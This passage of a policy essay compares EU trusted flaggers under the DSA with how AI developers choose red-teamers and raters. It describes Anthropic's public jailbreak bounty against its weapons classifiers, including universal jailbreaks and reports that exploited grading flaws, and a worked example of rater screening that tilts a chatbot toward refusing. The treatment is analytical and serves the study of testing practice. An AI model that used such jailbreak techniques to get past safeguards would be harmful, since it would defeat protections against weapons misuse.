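If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal, a national regulator would still have to rule on the application. Frontex has its headquarters in Warsaw, so under the DSA's ordinary rule the decision would fall to Poland, which had no trusted flaggers in April 2026. The regulator would have to consider non-binding advice from the Commission, which has publicly backed the application.

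### Rights holders and anti-piracy firms

Appelman and Leerssen judge copyright and trademark owners to be the most influential outside flaggers, mainly because of liability law. In both the United States and the EU, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice may have to pay damages, while one that ignores an NGO's complaint about a cruel but legal post risks only bad publicity. Unlike most NGOs, rights holders can also afford to search for violations on a large scale.

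Some platforms go beyond prioritizing flags and let certain rights holders remove content directly, which makes them both flagger and moderator. The platforms check these removals afterwards, if at all. YouTube's Content ID gives rights holders the same influence over uploads that nobody has looked at.

Child protection hotlines have comparable privileges, since platforms also block files that match the hotlines' hashes. Those privileges cause less conflict because the material is illegal in any context and almost nobody has a legitimate interest in publishing it. Copyright law, by contrast, has exceptions for quotation, parody and pastiche. Suppose a critic uses 40 seconds of a film to explain why its editing fails. An anti-piracy firm that flags the review can truthfully say that the footage belongs to the studio it represents. The studio loses nothing if the review disappears, and might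 even prefer it, so neither has much reason to pay a lawyer to consider the exceptions.

Reputational pressure, which eco relies on, works well for pirated copies of whole films, where everyone can agree on what counts as a mistake, but it works badly for the critic's review because the firm's clients are unlikely to complain about a mistake there.

Trusted flagger status accounts for only a small part of this influence. Many organisations have the status for intellectual property, but almost none of YouTube's copyright notices come from trusted flaggers. Rights holders already had faster channels of their own.

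This supports one of Appelman and Leerssen's main recommendations, that lawmakers stop building parallel flagging schemes and examine the private arrangements that already exist. Under Article 22, a designated anti-piracy firm must publish yearly figures on its notices and can lose its status, while a film studio with direct removal rights has no such duties.

### German flaggers and the US visa bans

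Advocacy groups send few notices but have caused the most political controversy. On 1 October 2024, Germany's regulator, the Federal Network Agency, named REspect! as its first trusted flagger. REspect! is a reporting office for online hate run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, said illegal content, hate and "fake news" could now be removed quickly.

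Critics such as Wolfgang Kubicki, a liberal politician, called this state censorship by proxy. Hateful and false statements are often lawful in Germany, and the announcement could give the impression that a publicly funded group would now have them removed. The agency correctly answered that the status covers only illegal content, that platforms make the decisions and that courts have the last word. But a regulator that describes its own scheme too broadly makes it easier for flaggers and platforms to misunderstand it too.

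HateAid became a trusted flagger in June 2025. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including HateAid's two leaders, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon. The others were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the heads of two organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, accused the five of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. A senior department official cited HateAid's trusted flagger status.

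HateAid called the bans an act of repression and said it would not be intimidated. The German government and the European Commission also condemned the bans. They argued that elected European legislators had passed the DSA and that it governs what happens in Europe.

The American complaint has some basis in how platforms work. German law punishes some insults that the US constitution protects. If a German group reports such an insult and the platform then finds that the post violates the platform's own policies, it may remove the post worldwide, including for Americans.

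In that case, though, the platform removed the post for breaking its own rules, and could have done so after a report from anyone. If a post breaks only German law, the platform will usually block it only in Germany. Trusted flaggers also send YouTube very few notices about hate and harassment. Coercion would require some penalty for refusing, and a platform may lawfully reject a trusted flagger's notice.

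Opponents within Europe make a related argument about the DSA as a whole. According to The European Conservative's *Rethink the Digital Services Act, Over 100 Experts Tell Brussels*, more than 100 experts signed a letter warning that the law could spread the strictest national limits on speech across the EU. The signatories describe trusted flaggers as private bodies with delegated powers of censorship. This overstates the flaggers' power, since Article 22 does not let them remove anything. But there is a real risk that one country's speech limits will spread to others, and some of the DSA's supporters share that concern.

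EFF and ARTICLE 19, which took part in the debates over the law, object to a passage in the draft guidelines suggesting that a trusted flagger's careful notice may help platforms identify the same content as illegal in other member states. This is reasonable for child sexual abuse material, but a lawyer's analysis of whether an insult to a politician is illegal in Germany is almost no help in judging whether it is illegal in Denmark.

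Both organisations also want protection for civil society groups that become trusted flaggers, because the role exposes them to abusive campaigns. The visa bans show that such pressure can come from a government as well as from anonymous users. An organisation whose director has been barred from the United States might avoid reporting an American politician's post. The DSA lets regulators withdraw a flagger's status if it loses its objectivity, but gives them few ways to protect flaggers from threats.

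HateAid has received German federal funding, which critics cite as a sign of government influence. Article 22 does not forbid this funding, since it requires independence only from platforms. The funding does not prove that a ministry chooses which posts HateAid reports. Checking for that would require comparing HateAid's reports about the government's opponents with its reports about the government's supporters, and its published totals are not detailed enough to do so.

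### Annual reports

Article 22(3) of the DSA requires every trusted flagger to publish a report on its notices at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under DSA*, the report has to cover the notices submitted, the types of illegal content and how the platforms responded. The DSA also requires the report to break the notices down by platform and explain how the flagger keeps its independence.

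Flaggers publish these reports, and most of what outsiders know about removal rates comes from them. For example, e-Enfance's figures show that YouTube rejected most of the notices e-Enfance sent. The public can now find out who the flaggers are and how much they report, so the Commission's critics can no longer say this information is missing, which was a fair complaint about voluntary programs when Appelman and Leerssen wrote.

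The reports are less useful for judging individual notices. Suppose a government body reports 1,000 posts under "risk for public security" and platforms remove 900. The annual report would look the same whether the posts were recruitment videos for a terrorist group or included a satirical song about the interior minister. It might also appear a year after the platforms removed the song.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) stresses this delay in *GNI urges European Commission to strengthen safeguards against government misuse*. Each request made by formal order under Article 9 has safeguards and a record, but a government flagger could get the same post removed and disclose only a yearly total. GNI also points out that a police force may flag content in a case it is investigating, a conflict of interest that the draft guidelines do not address.

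It proposes that annual reports disclose any government affiliation and break down the rates at which platforms act on notices and reject them. Readers could then see a pattern like the one in the drill figures without a freedom of information request. They would still need to see some of the posts to know whether the platforms had been right to remove them.

### Suspension and revocation

Under Article 22(6), if a platform has information that a trusted flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, it must send that information, with supporting documents, to the Coordinator that awarded the status. If the Coordinator finds legitimate reasons to investigate, it suspends the status until the investigation ends.

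Under Article 22(7), the Coordinator revokes an organisation's trusted flagger status if an investigation finds that the organisation no longer meets the conditions. The Coordinator can investigate on its own initiative or after receiving information from anyone, including a user whose post was removed. The organisation has a right to respond before the Coordinator decides.

No suspension or revocation of a trusted flagger's status has become widely known. The Commission counts 90 designations but doesn't report how many have been suspended or revoked. The scheme is young and most of its members were carefully vetted hotlines and associations, so the lack of known cases could mean that they have behaved well, but it could equally mean that nobody has checked.

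The procedure depends on platforms noticing a flagger's mistakes. Van de Kerkhof raises the risk that platforms will rubberstamp notices, and a platform that did so would not find inaccurate ones to report. EFF and ARTICLE 19 also want the guidelines to acknowledge evidence that platforms may examine trusted notices less thoroughly.

Defenders of the system point to the law. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) states that platforms remain responsible for verifying whether content is illegal. The draft also says that priority does not release them from handling every notice diligently and fairly, a passage that EFF and ARTICLE 19 support. A regulator could check whether platforms comply by repeating the blind re-review described earlier on a sample of trusted notices, but the DSA does not specifically require such a review.

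The procedure could also hurt a careful flagger that a platform finds inconvenient. A platform that rejects most of a flagger's notices could cite the rejections as proof that the notices were inaccurate. The Coordinator would have to judge the notices for itself, because the suspension takes effect before the investigation reaches a finding. A small association might lose priority treatment for its notices for months over a disagreement about the law.

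Only the Coordinator that awarded trusted flagger status can revoke it, although the status is valid throughout the EU, so a Spanish user with a complaint about a Lithuanian flagger has to persuade the Lithuanian regulator. The conditions for the status concern the quality of an organisation's work, so a flagger that reports accurately but protects only its clients or allies could be hard to remove. GNI's proposal that government-affiliated flaggers reapply every two years would at least make regulators review these flaggers without waiting for a complaint.

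### Statements of reasons and appeals

Appelman and Leerssen want platforms to at least tell users when a trusted flagger prompted a removal, because users cannot challenge an influence they don't know about. The DSA only partly requires this. The statement of reasons must disclose, where relevant, whether the decision followed a notice, but it identifies the sender only where strictly necessary.

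There are good reasons to withhold some names. A man who has published intimate pictures of his former partner should not learn that she contacted a helpline, and employees of an anti-racism group may face threats. Neither reason applies to a public authority. GNI therefore asks platforms to disclose government affiliation in the statement itself, which would tell users that a state body was behind the complaint without exposing any private person.

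The gaps in the public database of these statements also make it hard to count how many restrictions began with a trusted flagger.

A user who disagrees with a restriction has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform cannot decide the complaint by automation alone. Organisations whose notices the platform rejects can use the same procedure. Either the user or the organisation can then go to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decisions do not bind the platform, or to court.

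According to the European Commission, dispute settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Users probably took their strongest cases to these bodies, so the overturn rate is not an estimate of how often platforms err. The figures also don't separate out removals that followed a trusted flagger's notice, so they can't be used to compare flaggers.

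How well an appeal works depends on the information behind it. In the drill case, the account's owner appealed, and a reviewer restored the post. The police then wrote to Meta again, and Meta removed the post a second time eight days after restoring it. The owner could not take the decision to the Oversight Board because Meta's specialists had made it after a police request. The Board heard the case only because Meta referred it. EU users now have stronger rights, but an appeal still concerns only one user's post. The users affected by the other 164 removals of the track would each have had to appeal separately.

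Successful appeals could help identify inaccurate flaggers if platforms recorded which flagger prompted each overturned removal. Article 22(6) already counts information from users' complaints as possible evidence of inaccurate notices. With these records, 30 reversals involving one organisation would stand out, even if each user knew only about their own. The records would also help an accurate flagger answer its critics.

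## How AI developers choose red-teamers

AI developers pick their own red-teamers, much as YouTube picks its Priority Flaggers. The developers also decide what the testers look for, which version of a model the testers can use, and what happens to the findings.

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues described its process in November 2024 and expected the methods to keep changing as models improved.

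### Setting the areas to test

OpenAI's internal teams set the first priorities for testing a new model by working out who might use it to cause harm, and what kind of harm. They consider early test results, subjects that have caused problems under OpenAI's content policies before, and the ways they expect people to use the product.

Ideally, each area comes with questions for the testers to answer. In cybersecurity, testers might ask whether the model helps people find and exploit software weaknesses, and whether it makes an attack faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. This is more useful than asking whether the model ever explains hacking, since textbooks also do that.

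OpenAI's red-teaming areas range from law, medicine and privacy to elections and chemical weapons. Outside experts can change the list, but OpenAI chooses those experts with the first version in mind. If nobody on the staff has thought about farmers asking a chatbot how to mix pesticides, the company has no reason to invite an agronomist, the person most likely to raise the subject.

### Who gets an invitation

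OpenAI's outside testers can be individual experts, academic groups or companies that specialise in red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues write that the best mix of testers depends on the model and may vary by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. Scientists tested how well the o1 models, which OpenAI built to reason better, could develop protocols for biological experiments. For GPT-4, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services.

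Anthropic took public applications for one of its largest tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company tested classifiers meant to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. It ran the test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws.

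Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, all but six of them through the public application. The form asked about their experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited people with high scores, and also considered how much time they could give.

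This process was more open than YouTube's, which relies on local contacts and invitations. Unknown hobbyists could apply, and the people invited included newcomers as well as professors and experienced contractors. The same grader also assessed every applicant, which would be hard to arrange if several busy employees split 800 forms.

But the grader's scores were based only on what applicants wrote about themselves. A talented tester who wrote two blunt lines in poor English could score lower than a less talented applicant who wrote fluently. Applicants could also have asked a chatbot to write their answers. YouTube's action rate has faults too, but it measures work that a flagger has already done.

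The ethics score is harder to interpret. Anthropic had good reason to screen for ethics, because it told participants how the system was built and which of their attempts had worked. But a written answer mostly shows whether applicants know what a responsible tester is supposed to say. Suppose one applicant promises never to publish a flaw, while another would publish it if the company had done nothing after six months. Some security researchers would consider the second more ethical, but a developer might prefer the first.

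Anthropic's testers differed from the people it worried about because they had to pass an ethics screening, and criminals who want to misuse a model do not. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represent only some of the possible attackers. Not everybody who was invited took part. The researchers estimate that 183 people were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

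The application also selected for skill at getting past safeguards rather than knowledge of chemistry or biology. This made sense for a test of safeguards, but Anthropic still had to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. It used an automated grader, which compared each answer with key points from the answers of a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten of Anthropic's target questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers. Another report exposed a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers. Anthropic had recruited people who were good at finding the weakest part of a system, and they found flaws in parts it had not asked them to test.

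### What testers can use

A tester can examine a model at several stages of its development. The table summarises the options that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do in its early form | It is hard to use and unlike the final product |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Its safety may still differ from the product's |
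| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the product around it | Whether the combined safeguards block misuse | It may lack the systems that detect and respond to abuse |
| After release | How everything works together | Users already have the model |

If testers see only the finished product, they may learn that it refuses to explain how to make a poison, but not whether the underlying model could explain it if somebody later found a way around the refusal. If they see only an early version, many of their findings may be out of date by the time the company releases the product.

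The red-teamers in Anthropic's test attacked classifiers that were too strict to offer as a normal product. Those classifiers would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version with the same rules wrongly refused only about 1.74 percent, but the red-teamers had not tried to break it, so their results are evidence about the stricter version.

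In other respects, the test was harder on the classifiers than a real attack would be. Participants knew how the system worked, and for most of the program they could submit a second attempt after learning which answers had met the threshold. A real attacker without scientific training might not know whether an answer was good.

The instructions and the software also influence what testers try. OpenAI lets some testers choose what to test and gives others a fixed list of subjects. A chat window like ChatGPT's encourages people to explore, while a form designed for labeling leads them through set tasks. An API, which connects other software directly to the model, lets testers run many prompts automatically. A linguist who can't program may get little out of an API, and a security engineer may find a chat window too slow.

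### From a finding to an automated test

OpenAI records problems in a fixed format, which makes the records easy to reuse, but some problems don't fit it. For example, a model might give slightly worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect. Each answer could look acceptable on its own, so the problem would appear only when someone compared many of them. Ahmad and colleagues expect that developers will need richer records as conversations get longer and models use more tools.

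Anthropic required participants to submit the identification numbers of their messages as proof that a model had produced the reported output. HackerOne's staff then used Claude to grade the answers, and a Claude model had also helped choose the testers. Sharma and colleagues admit that it was difficult in grading to distinguish harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker.

Developers can turn red-teaming records into tests to rerun on later models. The choice of testers can affect these tests in ways nobody planned. OpenAI's testers spoke to GPT-4o in many voices and accents, and the recordings helped the company test whether the model performed and refused requests consistently across voices. If all the testers had come from one region, OpenAI would have needed another source for the other accents.

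Anthropic reused a random tenth of the queries from its program to compare safeguards. These queries succeeded about 14 percent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2 percent with a classifier checking the input, and 0.5 percent with a second classifier checking the output. They succeeded only about 16 percent of the time even against a model trained to be helpful but not safe, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Prompts that people write to attack one system can therefore be a poor measure of another.

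Anthropic trained the tested classifiers largely on examples written by models, so red-teamers had less direct influence on what the classifiers learned. At OpenAI, red-teamers' tests of an early version of a model might inform its later training, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Each company decides which findings to use. Gillespie and colleagues point out that outsiders do not know how many of the problems red-teamers find are ever fixed.

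### The UK's Technology Testing Defence

A developer's invitation does not make every test legal. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in the UK even if an AI model generates it, so a tester who checks whether a model can generate one risks breaking the law. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, explains that developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards against such images worked. That month Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

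The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers, called the Technology Testing Defence, through regulations that both houses of Parliament must approve. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular people or organisations, set conditions, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine, and can require testers to pay fees to cover the government's costs.

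An authorised tester can investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or whether a general-purpose model could produce it. The first kind of test matters because the Act also bans AI models optimised to create child abuse imagery. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the defence can let organisations possess such models for purposes like studying what they can do.

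The government widened its original proposal, which dealt only with child sexual abuse. The defence can now also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images published without consent. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that it can cover text too, such as advice on grooming a child. An authorised organisation could therefore test a chatbot as well as an image generator.

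The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only if the regulations have been made and the tester has an authorisation. Neither the Act nor the factsheet names any authorised testers. The Act's ban on optimised models has separate defences for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and for the intelligence agencies.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) predicts that the IWF will be among the designated testers, along with AI developers and other child protection groups. The IWF is an obvious candidate, since its assessors already judge images for its hash list. It had also seen reports of AI-generated child abuse material rise from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. But recognising an illegal image is different from finding out whether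 a model can be made to produce one, so the IWF might need help from engineers.

The minister has more freedom to choose testers than an EU regulator has to choose trusted flaggers. The Act does not require testers to be expert or independent, or require the government to publish their names, although the regulations could add such rules. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on individual authorisations. The UK Government defends this by comparing the choice to "a contractual or regulatory process" and arguing that it may need to authorise new testers quickly. This is reasonable when a new image generator can spread within days. The minister's freedom also means that a rejected child protection group might have no public list or criteria to use in challenging the decision.

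Testers get legal protection from authorisation and access from a developer's invitation. An authorised charity could examine a model that anyone can download, but it would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one. An expert invited by the developer would have access to the model but no protection under the Act until the minister authorised the work. If a developer got authorisation for itself, no outsider would need to see the results.

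In December 2026, Britain's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to these models, most of which come from the United States and China. This is a real risk for a small market with strict rules. But without such a law, developers can decide which independent testers see a model before its release.

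### Government institutes and independent evaluators

Some developers let government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test some models before release. A government institute has its own budget, so it depends less on a developer's goodwill than a contractor does. It still needs the developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model, unless a law requires access.

Ahmad and colleagues list independence as a benefit of outside testing because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. But an evaluator loses much of this independence if the developer chooses it, sets its tasks and approves what it publishes.

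Independent evaluators may also need deeper access than red-teamers usually get. Ahmad and colleagues write that this access might help with thorough capability testing and with interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally.

An evaluator with this much access may see evidence that the developer keeps confidential. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment of that evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could check the judgment without making the evidence public.

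Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold somebody accountable for the risks it uncovers. Without them, an evaluator can report reliable evidence of a serious weakness, and the developer can still decide on its own that the weakness is acceptable.

### Pay, secrecy and uninvited researchers

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak report, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. It paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the range. Earnings varied widely, because participants who found nothing received only $50, and only if they answered a survey about their hours.

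Paying only for success keeps costs down and attracts confident testers. It also deters people who cannot afford to work for nothing and specialists who can earn a reliable fee elsewhere. Participants in the study by Sharma and colleagues earned their reward when an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack after that. The researchers accept that larger incentives might have led to a more powerful attack.

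Other testers get no money. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies often reward outside experts with free use of their models, job opportunities or prestige. OpenAI's researchers worry that early access gives testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. It could also make testers less critical, because an academic whose next paper depends on seeing the next model early has a reason not to annoy the company, just as a hotline might go easy on a platform that funds it.

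Secrecy about the findings is sometimes necessary. A tester who publishes a working way around a safeguard makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse the model, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control of such information and responsible disclosure. But confidentiality agreements can cover much more. Gillespie and colleagues warn that these agreements can stop employees from raising concerns in public, and that they have long prevented content moderators from talking about their working conditions.

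The agreement could let testers publish how many problems they found while keeping their prompts confidential. For example, a tester who reported 12 serious problems, seven of which the company had fixed by launch, could publish both numbers. Developers usually control this information. OpenAI publishes selected examples and its testers' backgrounds in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. Readers could more easily see where testers disagree with a developer if the testers published their conclusions under their own names.

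Uninvited researchers are in a weaker position. A developer's safety systems may be unable to tell their tests from real attacks, and the developer can close their accounts for breaking its rules. The UK's new defence will not help them unless the minister authorises them. It also covers only offences involving sexual material, so it does not protect a researcher testing whether a model assists hackers or discriminates against job applicants.

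This probably affects who does independent research. A professor whose university has lawyers can take risks that a freelance researcher or a small charity cannot. Ordinary users have even less influence. Anyone in the EU can send a platform a notice about illegal content, but a ChatGPT user who sees a harmful answer can press a "thumbs down" button and choose a reason from a menu. Gillespie and colleagues find it unclear how this feedback reaches the people who design the model.

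### Large groups and small expert teams

Gillespie and colleagues argue that red-teaming always reflects somebody's values, because testers must decide what counts as a harm before they can report one. They compare it to early content moderation, when social media companies relied on their own staff, who often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. The companies also kept their reasoning private, so the public could not discuss it until something went wrong. AI developers now look for many of the same harms, from hate speech to self-harm, and they also began with categories they invented themselves.

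Researchers at Microsoft made the argument, drawing on their earlier studies of related work rather than new data about red teams. It is convincing for subjects like hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful. It applies less well to judging whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work, because a chemist can assess that. Even then, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and chemists have no special authority on that question.

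The essay also treats red-teaming as a labor issue. Developers use salaried staff, paid contractors and volunteers, and increasingly hire outside companies whose workers may be overseas. In an early project, Anthropic asked several hundred untrained online workers to make a chatbot behave badly and then assess how harmful its answers were. These workers had fewer protections than Anthropic's employees, although they produced both the attacks and the harm assessments.

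Red-teaming can be distressing. A red-teamer may have to imagine being a child abuser or a racist to guess what such a person would ask. Content moderators see terrible material that other people made, but red-teamers also try to get a model to produce it. Gillespie and colleagues describe a risk of "moral injury", the distress people feel after acting against their own values. They cite a study that found similar psychological difficulties among red-teamers, moderators and data labelers, but add that there is little research on red-teamers so far.

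Poor conditions can also affect the findings, since exhausted testers are likely to miss things. Letting people avoid subjects that upset them is humane, but the developer must then make sure someone else tests those subjects. Automation could spare people some of this work. Ahmad and colleagues hope it will free human testers for the most valuable tasks, whereas Gillespie and colleagues fear companies will forget about the people who still do the work.

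These problems are one reason to use small teams of experts, who are easier to pay and look after properly. Small teams also make it easier to keep dangerous findings secret. As models become more capable, testers need more knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous. A volunteer can recognise an insult but would probably miss a subtle improvement to a method for growing a virus.

A large, varied group of testers can notice problems that specialists with similar backgrounds overlook. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tested leading language models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the United States. The organisers made it possible for people without programming skills, including children, to take part. However, Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking people from marginalised groups to share their experience of discrimination for free can become exploitative.

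Which approach works better depends on how rare the necessary knowledge is. Suppose a model produces threats only in a language that one person in 100 speaks. A random group of 2,000 volunteers would include about 20 speakers, while a team of five chosen without regard to language would have a 95 percent chance of including none. Now suppose that only one person in 10,000 can recognise a dangerous answer about viruses. The 2,000 volunteers would have only an 18 percent chance of including such a person, but a developer could invite one.

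A developer has to know that it needs an expert before it can invite the right one. Anthropic could advertise for people who were good at jailbreaking because it already knew which safeguard it wanted to test. Threats in a rare language are harder to plan for, because a company that does not suspect the problem will not look for someone who speaks the language.

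## How AI developers choose raters and classifier labelers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its classifiers, but roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms where it collects human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). One rater usually matters much less than a red-teamer who finds a serious flaw, but together raters help determine how a model answers everyone. Developers often leave recruiting to data vendors, though they still influence the results by testing candidates, writing instructions and deciding what to do when raters disagree.

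### From 40 contractors to data vendors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes one of OpenAI's early selection processes in detail. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data vendor.

Candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked a model's answers. The researchers measured how often these choices matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. The researchers looked for agreement of at least 75 percent and an average grade of 6 or higher, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly.

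OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and three quarters were under 35.

The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with the contractors, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even on a small team, a few people can do much of the work. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) reports that five of 56 contractors supplied about half of the data for another OpenAI model, which answered questions by searching the web.

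Developers have since published less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build language models, found no further information about how OpenAI chose raters for GPT-4 and later work. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on "crowd workers", who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic promises to use only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices, but the paragraph does not name the platforms or describe the workers. An earlier system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, was similarly brief about the "data-labeling services and paid contractors" that helped supply Claude 4's training data.

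The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), gives the account of Katya, a writer who applied to the American vendor Mercor after AI had automated much of her field. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her about her résumé. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

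Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after Katya started, and Mercor later cancelled it.

In her next job, she rated real conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Tone is hard to judge without knowing what a product is for, since a blunt correction might suit a student preparing for an exam but discourage a beginner.

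Software can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. To train models on these tasks, developers pay professionals to write lists of criteria for good work. Such a list can have more influence than a single comparison because a developer can use it to grade any number of answers. If a lawyer writing criteria for legal advice forgets to include deadlines, the model may get full marks for advice that makes a client miss one.

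Pay depends on the kind of work. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes subject experts from the larger group of workers who label generic data. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the platform Outlier and its competitors, criticises companies for cutting wages to the bare minimum. Some of these contractors identified "inappropriate" responses, such as violent ones, so a company's lowest-paid workers may be making some of its safety judgments.

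A few vendors supply several competing developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's customers. Developers of general-purpose AI models provided about 91 percent of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor also wants more customers in Asia, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If a vendor sends similar people to competing developers, the developers' models may share blind spots that comparing those models will not reveal.

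Using vendors can also weaken vetting. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that many of the vendors lacked screening that could stop even people with basic technical training who wanted such weapons. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 of them. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

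Weak vetting matters for the labels as well as for access, because small amounts of corrupted data can alter a model.

### How comparisons become rewards

A reward model gives every answer a number, its reward. The gap between two rewards determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The probability is 50 percent if the rewards are equal, 75 percent if A's reward is higher by 1.1, and 90 percent if it is higher by 2.2.

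Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made more probable. For each comparison, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the reward model assigns the chosen answer a probability of 90 percent, the loss is 0.11. At 10 percent, the loss is 2.3, and training adjusts the two rewards much more strongly to reverse their order. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs in a ranking. Their raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which produced up to 36 pairs per prompt.

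Because the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, the raters' opinions affect it through the size of the gaps. If a share p of raters prefers A, the average loss is lowest when:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Nothing in this formula distinguishes a correct preference from a popular one, and changing the group of raters changes p.

Screening job candidates for agreement with researchers can greatly change the mix of views among raters. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician. Answer A tells one and answer B politely declines. Half of the candidates for a rating job prefer A, half prefer B, and the researchers prefer B. If the developer hires only candidates who agree with the researchers on this question, all of its raters will prefer B.

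The entry test has 20 comparisons. Everyone prefers the same answer on 12 of them, and the other eight divide the candidates the same way the joke does. Every candidate carelessly chooses the answer they like less 10 percent of the time. Candidates who share the researchers' taste will agree with them on 18 comparisons on average, or 90 percent. The others will agree on 11.6, or 58 percent. With a cutoff of 75 percent, nearly all of the first group will pass and nearly all of the second will fail.

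| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters' choices that favor declining | 50% | about 90% |
| Gap in reward in favor of declining | 0 | about 2.2 |

The two groups made equally few careless mistakes, but the test removed one of them because of its taste in jokes. A chatbot trained on these rewards will tend to decline, even though the original candidates were evenly divided.

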